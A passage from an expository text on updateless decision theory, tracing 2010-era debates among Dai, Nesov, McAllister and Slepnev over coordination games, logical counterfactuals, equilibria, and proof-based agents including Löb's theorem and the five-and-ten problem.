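Dai agreed that a person could easily find a winning answer. He wanted to know whether an algorithm designed for every decision problem could find one from logical correlations alone. Porter had considered a mapping from numbers to letters and then picked the letter it assigned to his own number, whereas UDT1 compares only the letters it could output for the input it has received.

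A designer could give UDT1 a tie-breaker that prefers A on input 1 and B on input 2. S would then win Dai's game but lose a version that pays only when the outputs match. If the tie-breaker were alphabetical order, S would win the matching version and lose Dai's. The two versions differ only in the names of one player's options, but no fixed rule for choosing between A and B on each input wins both. A designer would therefore have to know in advance which game S would play.

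### UDT1.1

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, compares mappings instead of single outputs. McAllister defines it by adding a set I of input-output mappings that the algorithm might implement. M now takes a mapping f and a sequence of histories E, and M(f, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm implemented f. The algorithm computes

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E), summed over all E,

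for every mapping in I and selects the one with the greatest value, f\*. Only then does it look at its input X, and it returns f\*(X). If it can remember f\*, it never has to repeat the calculation.

With two inputs and two outputs, there are four mappings.

| Mapping | On input 1 | On input 2 | History | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | A | A | E | 0 |
| S₂ | B | B | H | 0 |
| S₃ | A | B | F | 20 |
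| S₄ | B | A | G | 20 |

S₃ and S₄ tie, so UDT1.1 also needs a tie-breaker. But neither run uses its input at this step, so both compare the same four values and break the tie the same way. If the rule selects S₃, the run with input 1 returns A, the run with input 2 returns B, and together they earn 20. The same rule works for the matching version, where S₁ and S₂ tie at 20 and both runs select S₁.

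In this game, UDT1.1 also removes the need for a credence about the other run. A mapping specifies what the code returns on both inputs, so M can trace the world program and assign probability 1 to a single history. UDT1.1 therefore treats the output on the other input as part of its own choice, which fits the views of Spohn and Levi. M still needs graded credences about logical facts that no mapping determines, such as a remote digit of pi.

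Nesov doubted that a mapping could represent every strategy, because an agent may act several times, with each input depending on the agent's earlier actions. Dai replied that an input contains the agent's whole memory as well as its current perceptions. A later input therefore records the earlier ones, and a single mapping can specify what to do after each possible past. Nesov accepted this. McAllister raised the separate problem that an agent that cannot limit the size of its future memory may have infinitely many mappings to consider, in which case it cannot find the best one by computing the value of each in turn.

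Dai presented UDT1.1 only as a fix for agents with the same source code and preferences. McAllister asked how two agents with different code could coordinate if Omega labelled them with a spade and a club instead of 1 and 2. If the agents ordered the symbols differently, a tie-breaker based on order could make their outputs match. He thought the problem would disappear if each agent could read the other's code.

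The problem is harder when the agents have different preferences. In Dai's example, two otherwise identical agents each choose C or D, and both get nothing if their choices match. If their choices differ, the agent that chose D receives 5 and the other receives 4. If each agent selects the mapping that is best for itself, both choose D and receive nothing. Dai could see no principled way to decide which of them should settle for 4. He also suspected that logical correlations could not in general lead agents with different preferences to a good and fair outcome, since these correlations had failed even when both runs wanted the same thing.

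### The exchange on symmetry

The game came up again in June 2010, in a discussion that also involved McAllister. Nesov suggested that each copy could decide only its own action and treat the other copy as part of its environment. Dai answered that this was UDT1, and that he had given it up because of the numbered-copies game.

Nesov replied that Dai's argument relied on a symmetry that does not exist. Suppose that S in fact returns A on input 1 and B on input 2. Then the supposition that S returns B on input 1 is inconsistent and implies everything, even if no agent has the resources to prove the inconsistency. It therefore implies both that S returns A on input 2 and that S returns B on input 2. Dai could not infer one implication from another by exchanging the letters, and S could not use the true implications to decide which letter to choose.

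M assigns probabilities, and Nesov saw no reason why "if S(1) = A, then S(2) = B" and "if S(1) = B, then S(2) = A" should be equally probable. (S(1) is the output of S on input 1.) Dai answered that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two statements differently, and he could find nothing in UDT1 that did. Nesov replied that the numbers 1 and 2 are themselves different. M's probabilities express logical uncertainty, so they depend on what the agent can prove with limited resources, which depends in part on details of the implementation. He thought the asymmetry was inside M, the part of UDT1 that Dai had left unspecified.

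Nesov's reply answers the claim that UDT1 must fail, because McAllister's definition allows M to give different numbers on different inputs, and unequal credences can lead the two runs to different letters. But the reply does not show that UDT1 will succeed. Nothing Nesov said about limited resources guarantees that the difference between inputs 1 and 2 will lead the runs to different letters. An accident of implementation might make M expect A from the other run on both inputs, and then both runs would return B. McAllister then proposed conditions on M that would exclude versions that lose this game.

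Nesov recognised that UDT1.1 gives a simple algorithm and a real explanation of how the copies coordinate. The agent that exists before Omega hands out the numbers controls both copies and can choose a plan for both. He found it much less clear how a copy that had seen 1 could control one that had seen 2. But he did not think planning in advance was a general solution, because in most games the other player is not a copy and never was one. People would still expect two unrelated agents to be able to solve a coordination problem, so he expected to find a method that works from each agent's own position.

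### UDT as an equilibrium

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one contributor proposed a version of UDT that does not require the players to share any code. If all players have the same utility function, each should follow the simplest equilibrium that gives the highest expected utility, and keep to it whatever it observes during the game. The best joint plan in such a game is always an equilibrium, because if one player could raise the shared utility by changing only its own choice, the original plan would not have been the best.

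Other contributors questioned whether a player could safely adopt this rule alone. If copy 2 is going to return A for some other reason, copy 1 should return B, regardless of the best plan. The proposer accepted the weaker claim that players with a shared goal are justified in assuming the others will follow the rule, but remained unsure about the whole idea. Dai's game also has two equally good plans, F and G, so the players still need to break the tie in the same way.

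The proposer and another participant then disagreed about what UDT1.1 adds to UDT1. The other participant thought it selects among equilibria, while the proposer thought it makes more of them reachable and described two games to show the difference.

In one game, Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with buttons numbered 1 and 2. They win $100 each if both press button 1, $200 each if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. The game has two equilibria, and UDT1 can find the better one because if Alice and Bob run the same code on the same input, they press the same button, and button 2 pays more.

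The other game has only one equilibrium. An experimenter tells each player which button to press, and the two instructions may differ. The players win $500 each if both obey, $100 each if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. The proposer argued that UDT1 cannot solve this game, but meant a version of UDT1 that acts only on what it can prove. A player told to press button 1 cannot prove how much obeying will earn, because that depends on the other player, who may have received a different instruction. UDT1.1 can prove that the mapping "press the button named" earns $500.

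A version of UDT1 that uses probabilities avoids this trouble. Let p be the probability M assigns to the other player obeying if this player obeys, and q the probability if this player disobeys. Obeying is worth 500p + 100(1 − p) = 100 + 400p, and disobeying is worth 100q. Obeying is therefore at least as good for every p and q, and the two are equal only if M assigns probability 1 to the other player doing the opposite of this player. The other participant made much the same point, that obeying is better unless M assigns a negative correlation to the two players' choices.

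A similar difference appears if Dai's game pays a total of 30 for F and 20 for G. The proposer thought that UDT1 would still fail because it could not prove what either output earns. But suppose M gives the same positive credence r to the other run returning the opposite letter, whatever the input and output. On input 1, A is worth 30r and B 20r, so S returns A. On input 2, A is worth 20r and B 30r, so S returns B, and the runs earn 30. The unequal prizes provide the asymmetry that Dai could not find in UDT1. The original game is hard for the probabilistic version because F and G pay the same. The proposer conceded that the difference between UDT1 and UDT1.1 might be less sharp with probabilities, and that no one could settle this without a formal account of M.

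### The cost of UDT1.1 and a return to local choice

The first post of *UDT1.01* treats the versions of an agent in different situations as players in one game with a shared utility function. Such a game can have equilibria that are worse than the best plan. In the numbered-copies game, one such equilibrium is for each run to choose by flipping its own fair coin. Against a fair coin, A and B each win half the time, so neither run gains by changing alone, but the average utility is 10 when 20 is available. *UDT1.01* concludes that an agent seeking the best result must choose a whole policy in advance. It describes UDT1 as a player who acts as if its choice were independent of everyone else's. This description is too strong for runs with the same input, but it explains why UDT1 may stop at an inferior equilibrium.

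Choosing a whole policy takes an enormous amount of computation. If an agent has |O| possible observations and |A| possible actions at each of n steps, it can face about |O|ⁿ histories of observations. A policy assigns an action to each history, so there are about |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies. With two observations and two actions, a five-step policy covers 31 histories, which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies. For ten steps there are about 10³⁰⁸. No algorithm can avoid searching through the policies in every environment, because for any policy there is a possible environment that rewards only that policy.

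The agent must also choose its policy before it has learned anything, when it is least able to foresee what will happen. *UDT1.01* points out that UDT1.1 assumes the agent starts with a huge amount of information about its environment, without explaining where the agent got it. Uncertainty about mathematics makes this problem worse, because the agent fixes its policy before it has derived logical facts that might have changed its choice.

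*UDT1.01* therefore returns to local choice. It proposes restricting the kinds of environment that the agent might face and using a search like UDT1's to find a policy that no small change would improve. This approach does not guarantee coordination across situations, but the hope is that such a policy will usually be good enough.

A simple search that revises one output at a time can easily solve Dai's game. Starting from "A on both inputs", the search changes the output on input 1 to B, which raises the utility from 0 to 20, and then stops. If it revised both outputs at once, treating the other as fixed each time, it would move to "B on both inputs" and gain nothing. The game with the $100 and $200 buttons is harder for this search if Alice and Bob receive different inputs, such as their own names. If the search starts with both pressing button 1, changing either press alone reduces their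 winnings to nothing, so it stops at $100 each. UDT1.1 finds the $200 outcome because it compares whole mappings from inputs to outputs.

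## The 2010 argument over certainty

McAllister joined the June 2010 discussion on Nesov's side. Nesov had argued that M need not treat inputs 1 and 2 alike, and McAllister took this to mean that UDT1 could win the numbered-copies game. He tried to prove it by writing down an M that wins. Nesov rejected the proof, and the two then disagreed about whether M should be certain of an outcome it has not derived.

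The exchange took place in the comments on McAllister's post *UDT agents as deontologists*, which considers UDT from the position of the agent's builder. A builder who receives whatever the agent earns does best to program it to follow UDT, with the probabilities that the builder accepts when writing the code. McAllister then suggests viewing the agent as a deontologist, who cares about doing the right act and not about its consequences. For such an agent, the function that evaluates acts defines what is right, and the probabilities inside that function need not express beliefs. McAllister was referring to the probabilities of whole worlds, not the values of M, but he also argued from the builder's position when he defended certainty.

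### An M written by hand

McAllister uses Run1 for the run with input 1 and Run2 for the run with input 2. For each pair of input and output, M must give a probability to each of the four histories, which makes 16 numbers. Each set of four must sum to 1, and McAllister added that M should give probability 0 to any history that contradicts the supposed output. For example, M(1, B, E) must be 0 because Run1 returns A in history E. He chose the following values within these limits.

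| Supposition | History with probability 1 | Outputs of Run1 and Run2 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run1 returns A | F | A, B | 20 |
| Run1 returns B | H | B, B | 0 |
| Run2 returns A | E | A, A | 0 |
| Run2 returns B | F | A, B | 20 |

Run1 compares 20 with 0 and returns A. Run2 compares 0 with 20 and returns B. History F occurs, and the runs earn the full 20.

McAllister thought that this M also sensibly handled the outputs that were not returned. If someone interfered with Run1 alone and made it return B, Run2 would still return B, so history H would occur, as the table shows.

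Nesov called this cheating. He thought McAllister had chosen the strategies first and then written an M that produced them. A designer could use the same method to make an agent take any available action in any situation, and so could "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the best possible choice or that one makes the worst. For instance, a designer could just as easily write an M that makes each run certain that the other will return B, in which case both runs return A and earn nothing.

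An earlier version of McAllister's comment mistakenly gave M(2, A, H) the value 1, although Run2 returns B in history H. The mistake made no difference because histories E and H are both worth 0, and Run2 still chose B. An M can evidently be wrong about a supposed case and still produce the winning output.

McAllister replied that he had offered an existence proof. Dai had moved to UDT1.1 because he thought UDT1 could not solve the game, and a single UDT1 agent that solves it refutes that. Dai had not explained where M comes from, so McAllister saw no need to explain it either. Nesov answered that leaving an unknown thing unspecified is different from giving it an arbitrary structure. Both points are sound. The hand-built M shows that a winning UDT1 agent exists, but a builder who did not already know how to win would have no reason to choose it.

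### Three conditions that do not mention winning

McAllister then tried to select a winning M without assuming which choices win. He proposed three conditions:

- Binary: for each input and output, M gives probability 1 to one history and 0 to the rest.
- Accuracy: the utility that a run expects from the output it returns is the utility that it gets.
- Counterfactual accuracy: suppose that someone makes the algorithm return a different output on one input and leaves its outputs on all other inputs alone. On the supposition of that different output, M must give probability 1 to the history that would result.

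The binary condition allows 2⁴ = 16 functions. M has to answer four suppositions, since either of the two runs can be supposed to return A or B. Each supposition is compatible with two histories, one in which the other run returns A and one in which it returns B.

The 16 are easier to survey if we treat M's two answers for a run as one forecast of the other run. There are four possible forecasts. If the other run is forecast to return A whatever this run does, this run does best to return B, and if it is forecast to return B regardless, this run does best to return A. If the other run is forecast to return the same letter as this run, A and B are both worth 0 to this run, and if it is forecast to return the opposite letter, they are both worth 20. In these last two cases the run uses its tie-breaker, which here is alphabetical, and returns A.

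Each cell below gives the outputs of Run1 and Run2, the utility they earn, and the condition that the function fails, if any.

| Forecast for Run1 | Run2's forecast: always A | Run2's forecast: always B | Run2's forecast: same letter | Run2's forecast: other letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | B, B: 0, accuracy | **B, A: 20, passes** | B, A: 20, accuracy | B, A: 20, counterfactual accuracy |
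| Always B | **A, B: 20, passes** | A, A: 0, accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy |
| Same letter | A, B: 20, accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy | A, A: 0, counterfactual accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy |
| Other letter | A, B: 20, counterfactual accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy | A, A: 0, accuracy |

Two functions pass, and both win. McAllister's hand-built M leads to history F, and M's mirror image leads to G.

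McAllister reached this result by cases instead of listing every function. He began with M's answers for Run1, worked out what Run1 would return, and then filled in the answers for Run2 that would be true given that output. Suppose M forecasts that Run2 will return the same letter as Run1. Run1 then expects 0 from either output, and McAllister tried both ways of breaking the tie. Whichever letter Run1 returns, Run2 has a correct forecast of it and returns the other letter. Run1 therefore gets 20 instead of the 0 it expected, which violates accuracy. If M instead forecasts that Run2 will return the other letter, Run1 expects 20 from either output and gets 20. But if someone changed Run1's output alone, the letters would match and the runs would earn nothing, so M fails counterfactual accuracy. The argument has six endings, four of which violate at least one condition.

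The full table also shows how much each condition contributes, which McAllister did not calculate. Accuracy rules out 11 of the 16 functions. Of the remaining five, four win and one loses. The losing function forecasts for each run that the other will return the same letter. Both runs then return A and get nothing, as they expected, so the forecast is accurate. This is the first possibility Dai had considered, in which logical correlation makes the two outputs match. Counterfactual accuracy rules out this function, because if Run1 alone had returned B, Run2 would still have returned A and the runs would have won.

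Six of the 16 functions win with an alphabetical tie-breaker. Accuracy removes two of those six, and counterfactual accuracy removes two more. The conditions therefore exclude some functions that win, but McAllister claimed only that every function that passes them wins.

### Why the survivors are equilibria

Suppose that Run1 in fact returns A and Run2 returns B. Accuracy requires M to be right about what Run1 gets from returning A, which depends on Run2 returning B. Counterfactual accuracy requires M to predict that Run2 would still return B if Run1 returned B. M must therefore predict that Run2 returns B whether Run1 returns A or B, and Run1 picks the best output given that prediction. The same reasoning applies to Run2.

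So each run takes the other's actual output as fixed and makes the best reply to it. The two outputs then form a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, which is an equilibrium with no randomising. The conditions select winning functions because both such equilibria in Dai's game happen to be the best outcomes available.

Counterfactual accuracy is a strong assumption about logical counterfactuals. It requires a run to ignore any logical correlation between outputs on different inputs. The run still takes into account its correlation with other runs that receive the same input, because changing the algorithm's output on that input changes all of those runs.

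The binary condition adds nothing in Dai's game, where every history is worth either 0 or 20. If M divided its probability between E and F on the supposition that Run1 returns A, Run1 would calculate an expected value for A between 0 and 20, which no history has. Accuracy therefore already rules out a graded credence about the output that a run actually returns, and counterfactual accuracy requires probability 1 for the other output.

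But accuracy in this sense is a standard for certainties. Someone who gives credence 1/10 to each possible value of an unknown digit of pi expects 10 cents from a ticket that pays $1 if the digit has a particular value, and receives either a dollar or nothing. That does not make the credence bad. McAllister introduced the accuracy condition by reasoning that if M is certain, it ought also to be right, so the condition gives no independent reason to prefer certainty to graded credence.

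He thought the binary and accuracy conditions were plausible for such a simple problem, but suspected that other problems would require something much subtler than counterfactual accuracy. He would not have been surprised to find a game in which the accuracy condition ruled out every winning UDT1 agent.

### Nesov's objections and the builder's tie-breaker

Nesov asked which of the two surviving functions M would be. Nothing in the conditions favours F over G. He thought that if neither conclusion is better, M should give an uncertain answer, and it was unclear to him why McAllister singled out the two functions that give certain answers. A person who studies the game cannot tell which conclusion is right, and Nesov saw no reason why the agent could.

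McAllister asked in return whether Nesov would find it just as reasonable to require that M(1, A, E) be 0.5. He then answered the question about selection by considering the agent's builder. A builder who could not choose between the two functions would never finish the agent, but any further rule, even alphabetical order, would let the builder choose one and produce an agent that wins. The rule would not need any information about which agents win, because both do.

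This tie-breaker has a different role from the alphabetical one in UDT1. UDT1 applies its rule separately in each run, to the letters A and B, so both runs return A. McAllister's builder applies its rule once, to two complete functions that each cover both inputs, and both runs then use the selected function. The finished agent counts as UDT1, but its runs coordinate because a single choice covers both of them, much as in UDT1.1.

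Nesov replied that nobody chooses M's values for a particular game. M is a general algorithm that takes a world program, a possible history and a supposed output, and estimates how plausible it is that the program would run that way. The builder chooses the algorithm, and the algorithm's reasoning determines the probabilities. With more computing resources, it would analyze the problem better and give different probabilities.

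Nesov concluded from this that M should be uncertain where it is unclear how to infer what will happen. To be absolutely certain of history F, M would have to have inferred F, and he could not see how anyone could do that from the statement of the game. He added that M might still know something that makes one outcome seem slightly more likely, and that this might be enough to solve the coordination problem.

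McAllister tried to state the position in his own terms. On this view, the nature of mathematical inference under limited computation determines one ideal M. The ideal M has definite values for a given game and amount of computation, so a builder should not choose them by alphabetical order. It might be binary for Dai's game, or it might be graded however much computation it had. McAllister's conditions would then be progress only if he could explain why the ideal M meets them. Nesov more or less agreed. He saw no point in insisting on a single M, but he thought the criteria for choosing one should not be specific to a particular game.

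They also differed about what a solution would look like. McAllister suggested that Nesov wanted a formal decision theory that would lead a builder to build a winning UDT1 agent. Nesov answered that UDT was a science problem rather than an engineering one. He said people could build UDT agents that lose because they did not yet understand what mathematical intuition is, and that further study would show which designs were wrong. He accepted a restated version of McAllister's suggestion, but expected the eventual theory to revise UDT1 rather than just extend it.

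Much of the disagreement depends on whose knowledge M expresses. In his write-up, McAllister defines the possible histories of a program as those it might produce "so far as the algorithm or its writers know", which could mean the program's knowledge or its builder's. If M expresses the builder's knowledge, the builder can make F certain by installing an M that leads to F. That certainty resembles an intention, like the states that Ramsey would not have counted as beliefs. If M expresses what the program has worked out for itself, being certain of F without a derivation is a guess, even though it comes true.

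McAllister has a partial answer to the complaint that he fitted M to one game. His conditions do not include the letters or payoffs of Dai's game, so M could carry out the elimination itself for each new game. Both runs would examine the same functions in the same order and select the same one. The procedure would be slow, since three possible outputs for each of two runs give 729 binary functions to examine but only 9 mappings from inputs to outputs, and two outputs for each of three runs give 4,096 functions and 8 mappings.

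Such an M would also partly meet the demand for inference. Elimination alone establishes only that F or G will occur. But once the tie-breaker is part of the code, the code determines which one occurs, and a program that knew its own tie-breaker could derive the answer. Nesov's objection still holds for an M that can reason only from the rules of the game.

Nesov briefly sketched another way for M to reach an answer. M could assume each whole strategy and try to prove what the overall outcome would be, even though the run that consulted it was choosing only its own output. The two runs are the same program until they receive their inputs, so a conclusion about the program would apply to both. This would place UDT1.1's comparison of strategies inside M. Nesov promised a fuller description if the idea worked out.

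### How small a tilt is enough

Neither McAllister nor Nesov calculated what a slight tilt would achieve, so the arithmetic below is not theirs. Let r be Run1's credence that Run2 returns B, and suppose r does not depend on what Run1 does. Run1 expects 20r from returning A and 20(1 − r) from returning B, so it returns A whenever r is above one half. Similarly, if s is Run2's credence that Run1 returns A, Run2 returns B whenever s is above one half.

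Nesov was right that the runs can coordinate without M being certain of anything. Credences of 0.51 in both runs are enough. In each run, the better output then has an expected value of 10.2 and the other 9.8, so Run1 returns A, Run2 returns B, and they earn 20. If both credences are 0.49, the runs return B and A and also earn 20.

The two credences have to match. If r is 0.51 and s is 0.49, both runs return A and earn nothing. If unrelated implementation details made each credence equally likely to fall above or below one half, the runs would win half the time, no better than tossing coins.

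The two credences would match if they came from the same source. Nesov had suggested that M's probabilities might depend on how many extra assumptions a proof search needs, with each assumption lowering the probability. Suppose that M needs five assumptions to derive F and six to derive G, and that each one halves the weight. F then has twice the weight of G, and if M ignores the other histories, it gives F probability 2/3. Run1's credence that Run2 returns B and Run2's credence that Run1 returns A are then both 2/3, and the runs win.

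This works only if M keeps those credences fixed when it supposes that a run returns A or B. If M instead conditions on the supposed output, only F remains when it supposes that Run1 returns A, and only G remains when it supposes that Run1 returns B. Both outputs are then worth 20, so the tilt disappears and both runs break the tie by returning A. Nesov's tilt therefore needs an assumption much like McAllister's counterfactual accuracy, namely that the other run's output would be the same whatever this run returned.

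A credence of 0.51 is also unstable under further reasoning. An M with more time could work out that Run1 returns A when r is 0.51. Run2's credence that Run1 returns A should then rise to 1, and Run2 returns B. Once M works that out too, r should also be 1. These are the values in McAllister's hand-built M. If both runs start from 0.49, the same steps lead to certainty of G.

Credences of exactly one half are also unstable. Both runs then face a tie and return A, so anyone who traced the effect would conclude that r should be 0 and s should be 1. The two certain functions are the game's only fixed points, because only they remain correct after M takes their effects into account. Graded credence therefore suits M until it has finished tracing the effects of its credences, when certainty becomes suitable instead.

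Even then, the order of the steps can determine which certainty M reaches. Suppose again that r is 0.51 and s is 0.49. If M examines Run1 first, it finds that Run1 returns A, raises s to 1, and ends with F. If it examines Run2 first, it finds that Run2 returns A, lowers r to 0, and ends with G. If it revises both credences at the same time, it sets r to 0 and s to 1. It then finds that both runs return B, reverses both credences, finds that both runs return A, and never settles. Some rule or shared device has to prevent this, and later work uses oracles that all the players consult.

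### Games with a better and a worse equilibrium

The conditions are less successful when a game has a bad equilibrium. In the button game, Alice and Bob get $100 each if both press button 1 and $200 each if both press button 2. Suppose again that they receive different inputs. An M that makes each of them certain that the other will press button 1 meets all three conditions. Each expects $100 and gets it, and M also correctly predicts that both would have won nothing if either had pressed button 2 alone.

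An M that leads both players to press button 2 also passes, so the conditions allow either result. A builder who broke the tie in numerical order would choose the worse one. An even credence does better here. It gives button 1 an expected value of $50 for each player and button 2 an expected value of $100, so both press button 2. They would do the same with any credence above 1/3 that the other will press it.

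A builder could repair the conditions by selecting the surviving function with the highest utility. When the runs share a utility function, the best joint plan is an equilibrium, so this rule always finds it. But the rule then gives the same result as UDT1.1 and takes more steps to do so.

An even credence can also lead to a worse result. In a stag hunt, two hunters choose separately whether to hunt stag or hare. Each receives 4 if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone receives 0, and one who hunts hare receives 3 whatever the other does. McAllister's conditions allow both hunters to choose stag or both to choose hare. With an even credence about the other's choice, stag has an expected value of 2 and hare has a value of 3, so both choose hare and receive 3 when they could have had 4. Stag is the better choice only if a hunter's credence that the other will hunt stag is above 3/4.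 If M then traces the effect of the even credence, it becomes certain of hare, which makes the worse result permanent.

This result depends on the hunters' preferences. If they valued the sum of their payoffs, as the runs in Dai's game do, the payoffs would total 8 for two stag hunters, 6 for two hare hunters, and 3 for one of each. At even credence, stag would be worth 5.5 and hare 4.5, so both would hunt stag. More generally, if two players share a utility function and a mismatch is worth the same whichever player chooses which option, even credence favours the better match, because the mismatch adds the same amount to the value of both options.

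With three players, a shared utility function no longer ensures that even credence leads to the best equilibrium. Suppose the utility is 4 if all three hunt stag, 0 if exactly one hunts hare, 2 if two do, and 3 if all three do. A player who gives each of the others an independent even chance of hunting stag expects 1.5 from hunting stag and 1.75 from hunting hare, so all three hunt hare and get 3 instead of 4. Even credence is therefore not a general method for finding the best equilibrium, although it works well in the button game.

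### Players with different preferences

Dai was not sure that McAllister had answered Nesov. He asked whether reasonable conditions on M could help when the players want different things, since he ultimately wanted to solve games of that kind. If they could not, he thought the discussion might be moot.

In matching pennies, one player wins $1 from the other if they choose the same letter and loses $1 if they choose different letters. Whatever pair they choose, one of them would have done better to switch. No pair of definite outputs is therefore an equilibrium, so no M meets McAllister's three conditions. At least one M does meet them when all the runs share one utility function and have finitely many outputs to choose from.

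An even credence at least gives both players an answer in matching pennies, since each option has an expected value of 0 for each of them. But two programs that break ties alphabetically both return A, so the player who wants the letters to match wins every time. The even credence is wrong for these programs, but it would be correct if each player tossed a fair coin that the other could not predict, which is the game's only equilibrium.

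In Dai's own harder example, the agents cannot choose randomly. If their choices differ, the one that chooses D gets 5 and the other gets 4, but they get nothing if their choices match. McAllister's conditions leave two definite equilibria, one in which the first agent gets the 5 and one in which the second does. Either is much better than the result when each agent has even credence about the other's choice. D is then worth 2.5 and C is worth 2, so both agents choose D and get nothing.

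A credence slightly above one half is not enough here either. An agent that gives credence q to the other choosing D values C at 4q and D at 5(1 − q), so it chooses C only if q is above 5/9, about 0.556. At 0.51 it still chooses D. If the agents could randomise, they would have a third equilibrium, in which each chooses D with probability 5/9. Each would then get 20/9 on average, about 2.2, which is less than the 4 that the worse-off agent gets in either definite equilibrium.

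Certainty therefore helps in this game only if both agents are certain of the same outcome. Someone who builds both agents can arrange that with a tie-breaker. If each agent has its own builder, each builder would prefer the equilibrium that gives their agent 5, and if both make their agents certain of that outcome, both agents choose D. Dai thought that the agents would have to rely on accidental details of their construction to settle who gets 5, but he could not say how that reasoning would go. Nesov expected that specific examples would require a much better understanding of how an agent should explore the consequences of its choices.

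Dai also wanted whatever reasoning solved this game to give a sensible answer in the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Under McAllister's conditions, each player takes the other's choice as fixed, so defecting is better by 2 if the other cooperates and by 1 if the other defects. Only mutual defection meets the conditions, even when the players run nearly the same code and differ only in their labels and in whose payoff they value.

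The binary condition does not cause that result. If M is certain that the other player will make the same choice, both players cooperate. Each expects 3 and gets 3, so this M is binary and accurate. It fails counterfactual accuracy, because if someone changed one player's choice alone, the other would still cooperate. A graded M can also lead to cooperation. If a player's credence that the other cooperates is 0.9 when it cooperates itself and 0.1 when it defects, it expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting.

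## Agents that act only on proof, 2010 to 2014

Nesov objected to McAllister's M because nobody could infer history F from the statement of the game. An agent can meet that objection by being certain only of what it has proved. Vladimir Slepnev, another LessWrong contributor, described such an agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on ideas of Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. The agent uses no probabilities. It is certain of an outcome if it has a proof and otherwise has no credence about it either way, so it also departs from binary certainty.

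### Choosing by theorem

In Slepnev's model, the world is a program that takes no input and returns a utility. It calls the agent as a subprogram, and the agent can read the code of both. In *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010), Nesov notes that controlling such a program sounds impossible, because its code already determines its output. But that output depends logically on what the agent returns, and the agent can look for the dependence as follows:

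1. Search all proofs up to a fixed length for theorems of the form "if the agent returns a, the world returns u".
2. Pick the theorem with the greatest u.
3. Return the a in that theorem.

Slepnev applies this to Newcomb's problem, replacing the predictor with a second call to the agent. The open box holds $1,000. The world program puts $1,000,000 in the closed box if the agent returns 1 (take only the closed box) and leaves it empty if the agent returns 2 (take both). The agent can prove from the world program's code alone that returning 1 yields $1,000,000 and returning 2 yields $1,000, so it returns 1.

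The theorem about returning 2 has a false premise, since the agent does not return 2. In ordinary logic, any conditional with a false premise is true, so "if the agent returns 2, the world returns a trillion dollars" is true. But the agent cannot prove it. If it did, it would return 2 and receive $1,000, and its proof system would have proved a falsehood. When the agent acts on a theorem, it makes the premise true, so the conclusion must be true too.

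A commenter on the post extended the argument to values that are too low. Suppose the agent also proved that returning 1 yields nothing. Together with the theorem about $1,000,000, this would imply that the agent does not return 1. The agent could then prove that returning 1 yields any sum, however large, and would return 1 to get it, contradicting its proof that it does not return 1. This protection works only if the limit on proof length leaves room for the extra steps.

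It also covers only the agent's reasoning about itself. Slepnev warned that an agent reasoning about another agent this way would fail miserably. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* describes a program that always answers Low, where High, Med and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. Anyone can prove that the program does not answer Med, so "if it answers Med, the result is 3" is a theorem, and a search for the program's best answer may recommend Med.

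### Löb's theorem and the five-and-ten problem

Someone who trusts a proof system, such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, will accept that if the system proves a statement P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, which is also why DupocBot cooperates with itself, the system itself can prove this implication only when it can already prove P.

One derivation of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Suppose a system proves "if P has a proof, P is true". Adding "P is false" to its axioms gives an enlarged system, which proves that the original one has no proof of P. The new axiom leads to a contradiction only if the original system proves P, so the enlarged system in effect proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind can do that. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent, so the original system proves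 P.

This theorem causes a problem for some agents that act on proofs. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. In the *Embedded Agency* version, the agent searches for a proof of two claims, "if I take the 5, I get x" and "if I take the 10, I get y". It takes the 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and otherwise it takes the 10.

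Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5, it gets $5, and if it takes the 10, it gets nothing". The trap works as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof and that the agent searches long enough to find it.
2. The agent takes the 5, because P values it more highly.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half is a conditional with a false premise and is also true.

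The agent's own proof system can carry out this argument, so the system proves that if P has a proof, P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system also proves P. The agent finds that proof and takes the 5. *Embedded Agency* calls this a spurious proof. Every step in it is valid, and searching for longer does not help, because a long search is how the agent finds the proof.

An agent could instead search short proofs first and act as soon as it knew the value of both bills. It would then take the 10, because a short proof establishes the true values. But spurious proofs can also be short, a problem Slepnev credits the researcher Benja Fallenstein with noticing first. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) adds a long computation that the world must complete before it pays the $10. The natural proof has to follow that computation to the end, while the spurious proof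 can leave it out and stay about the same length. If the world paid nothing after the long computation, the agent might take the 5, now the right choice, for the same bad reason.

Length therefore does not separate genuine consequences from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a case in which the false value does not even depend on a proof that the agent will not take the action. The world pays 5 for output 2. For output 1, it pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it is not. The agent returns 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that output 1 earns 10. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, output 1 would earn 10. But Peano arithmetic cannot then prove this, because such a proof would make the agent return 1 and would let Peano arithmetic prove its own consistency. The agent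 therefore returns 2. Peano arithmetic can prove that output 1 earns 0, because the agent would return 1 only if Peano arithmetic had proved itself consistent, which only an inconsistent system can do.

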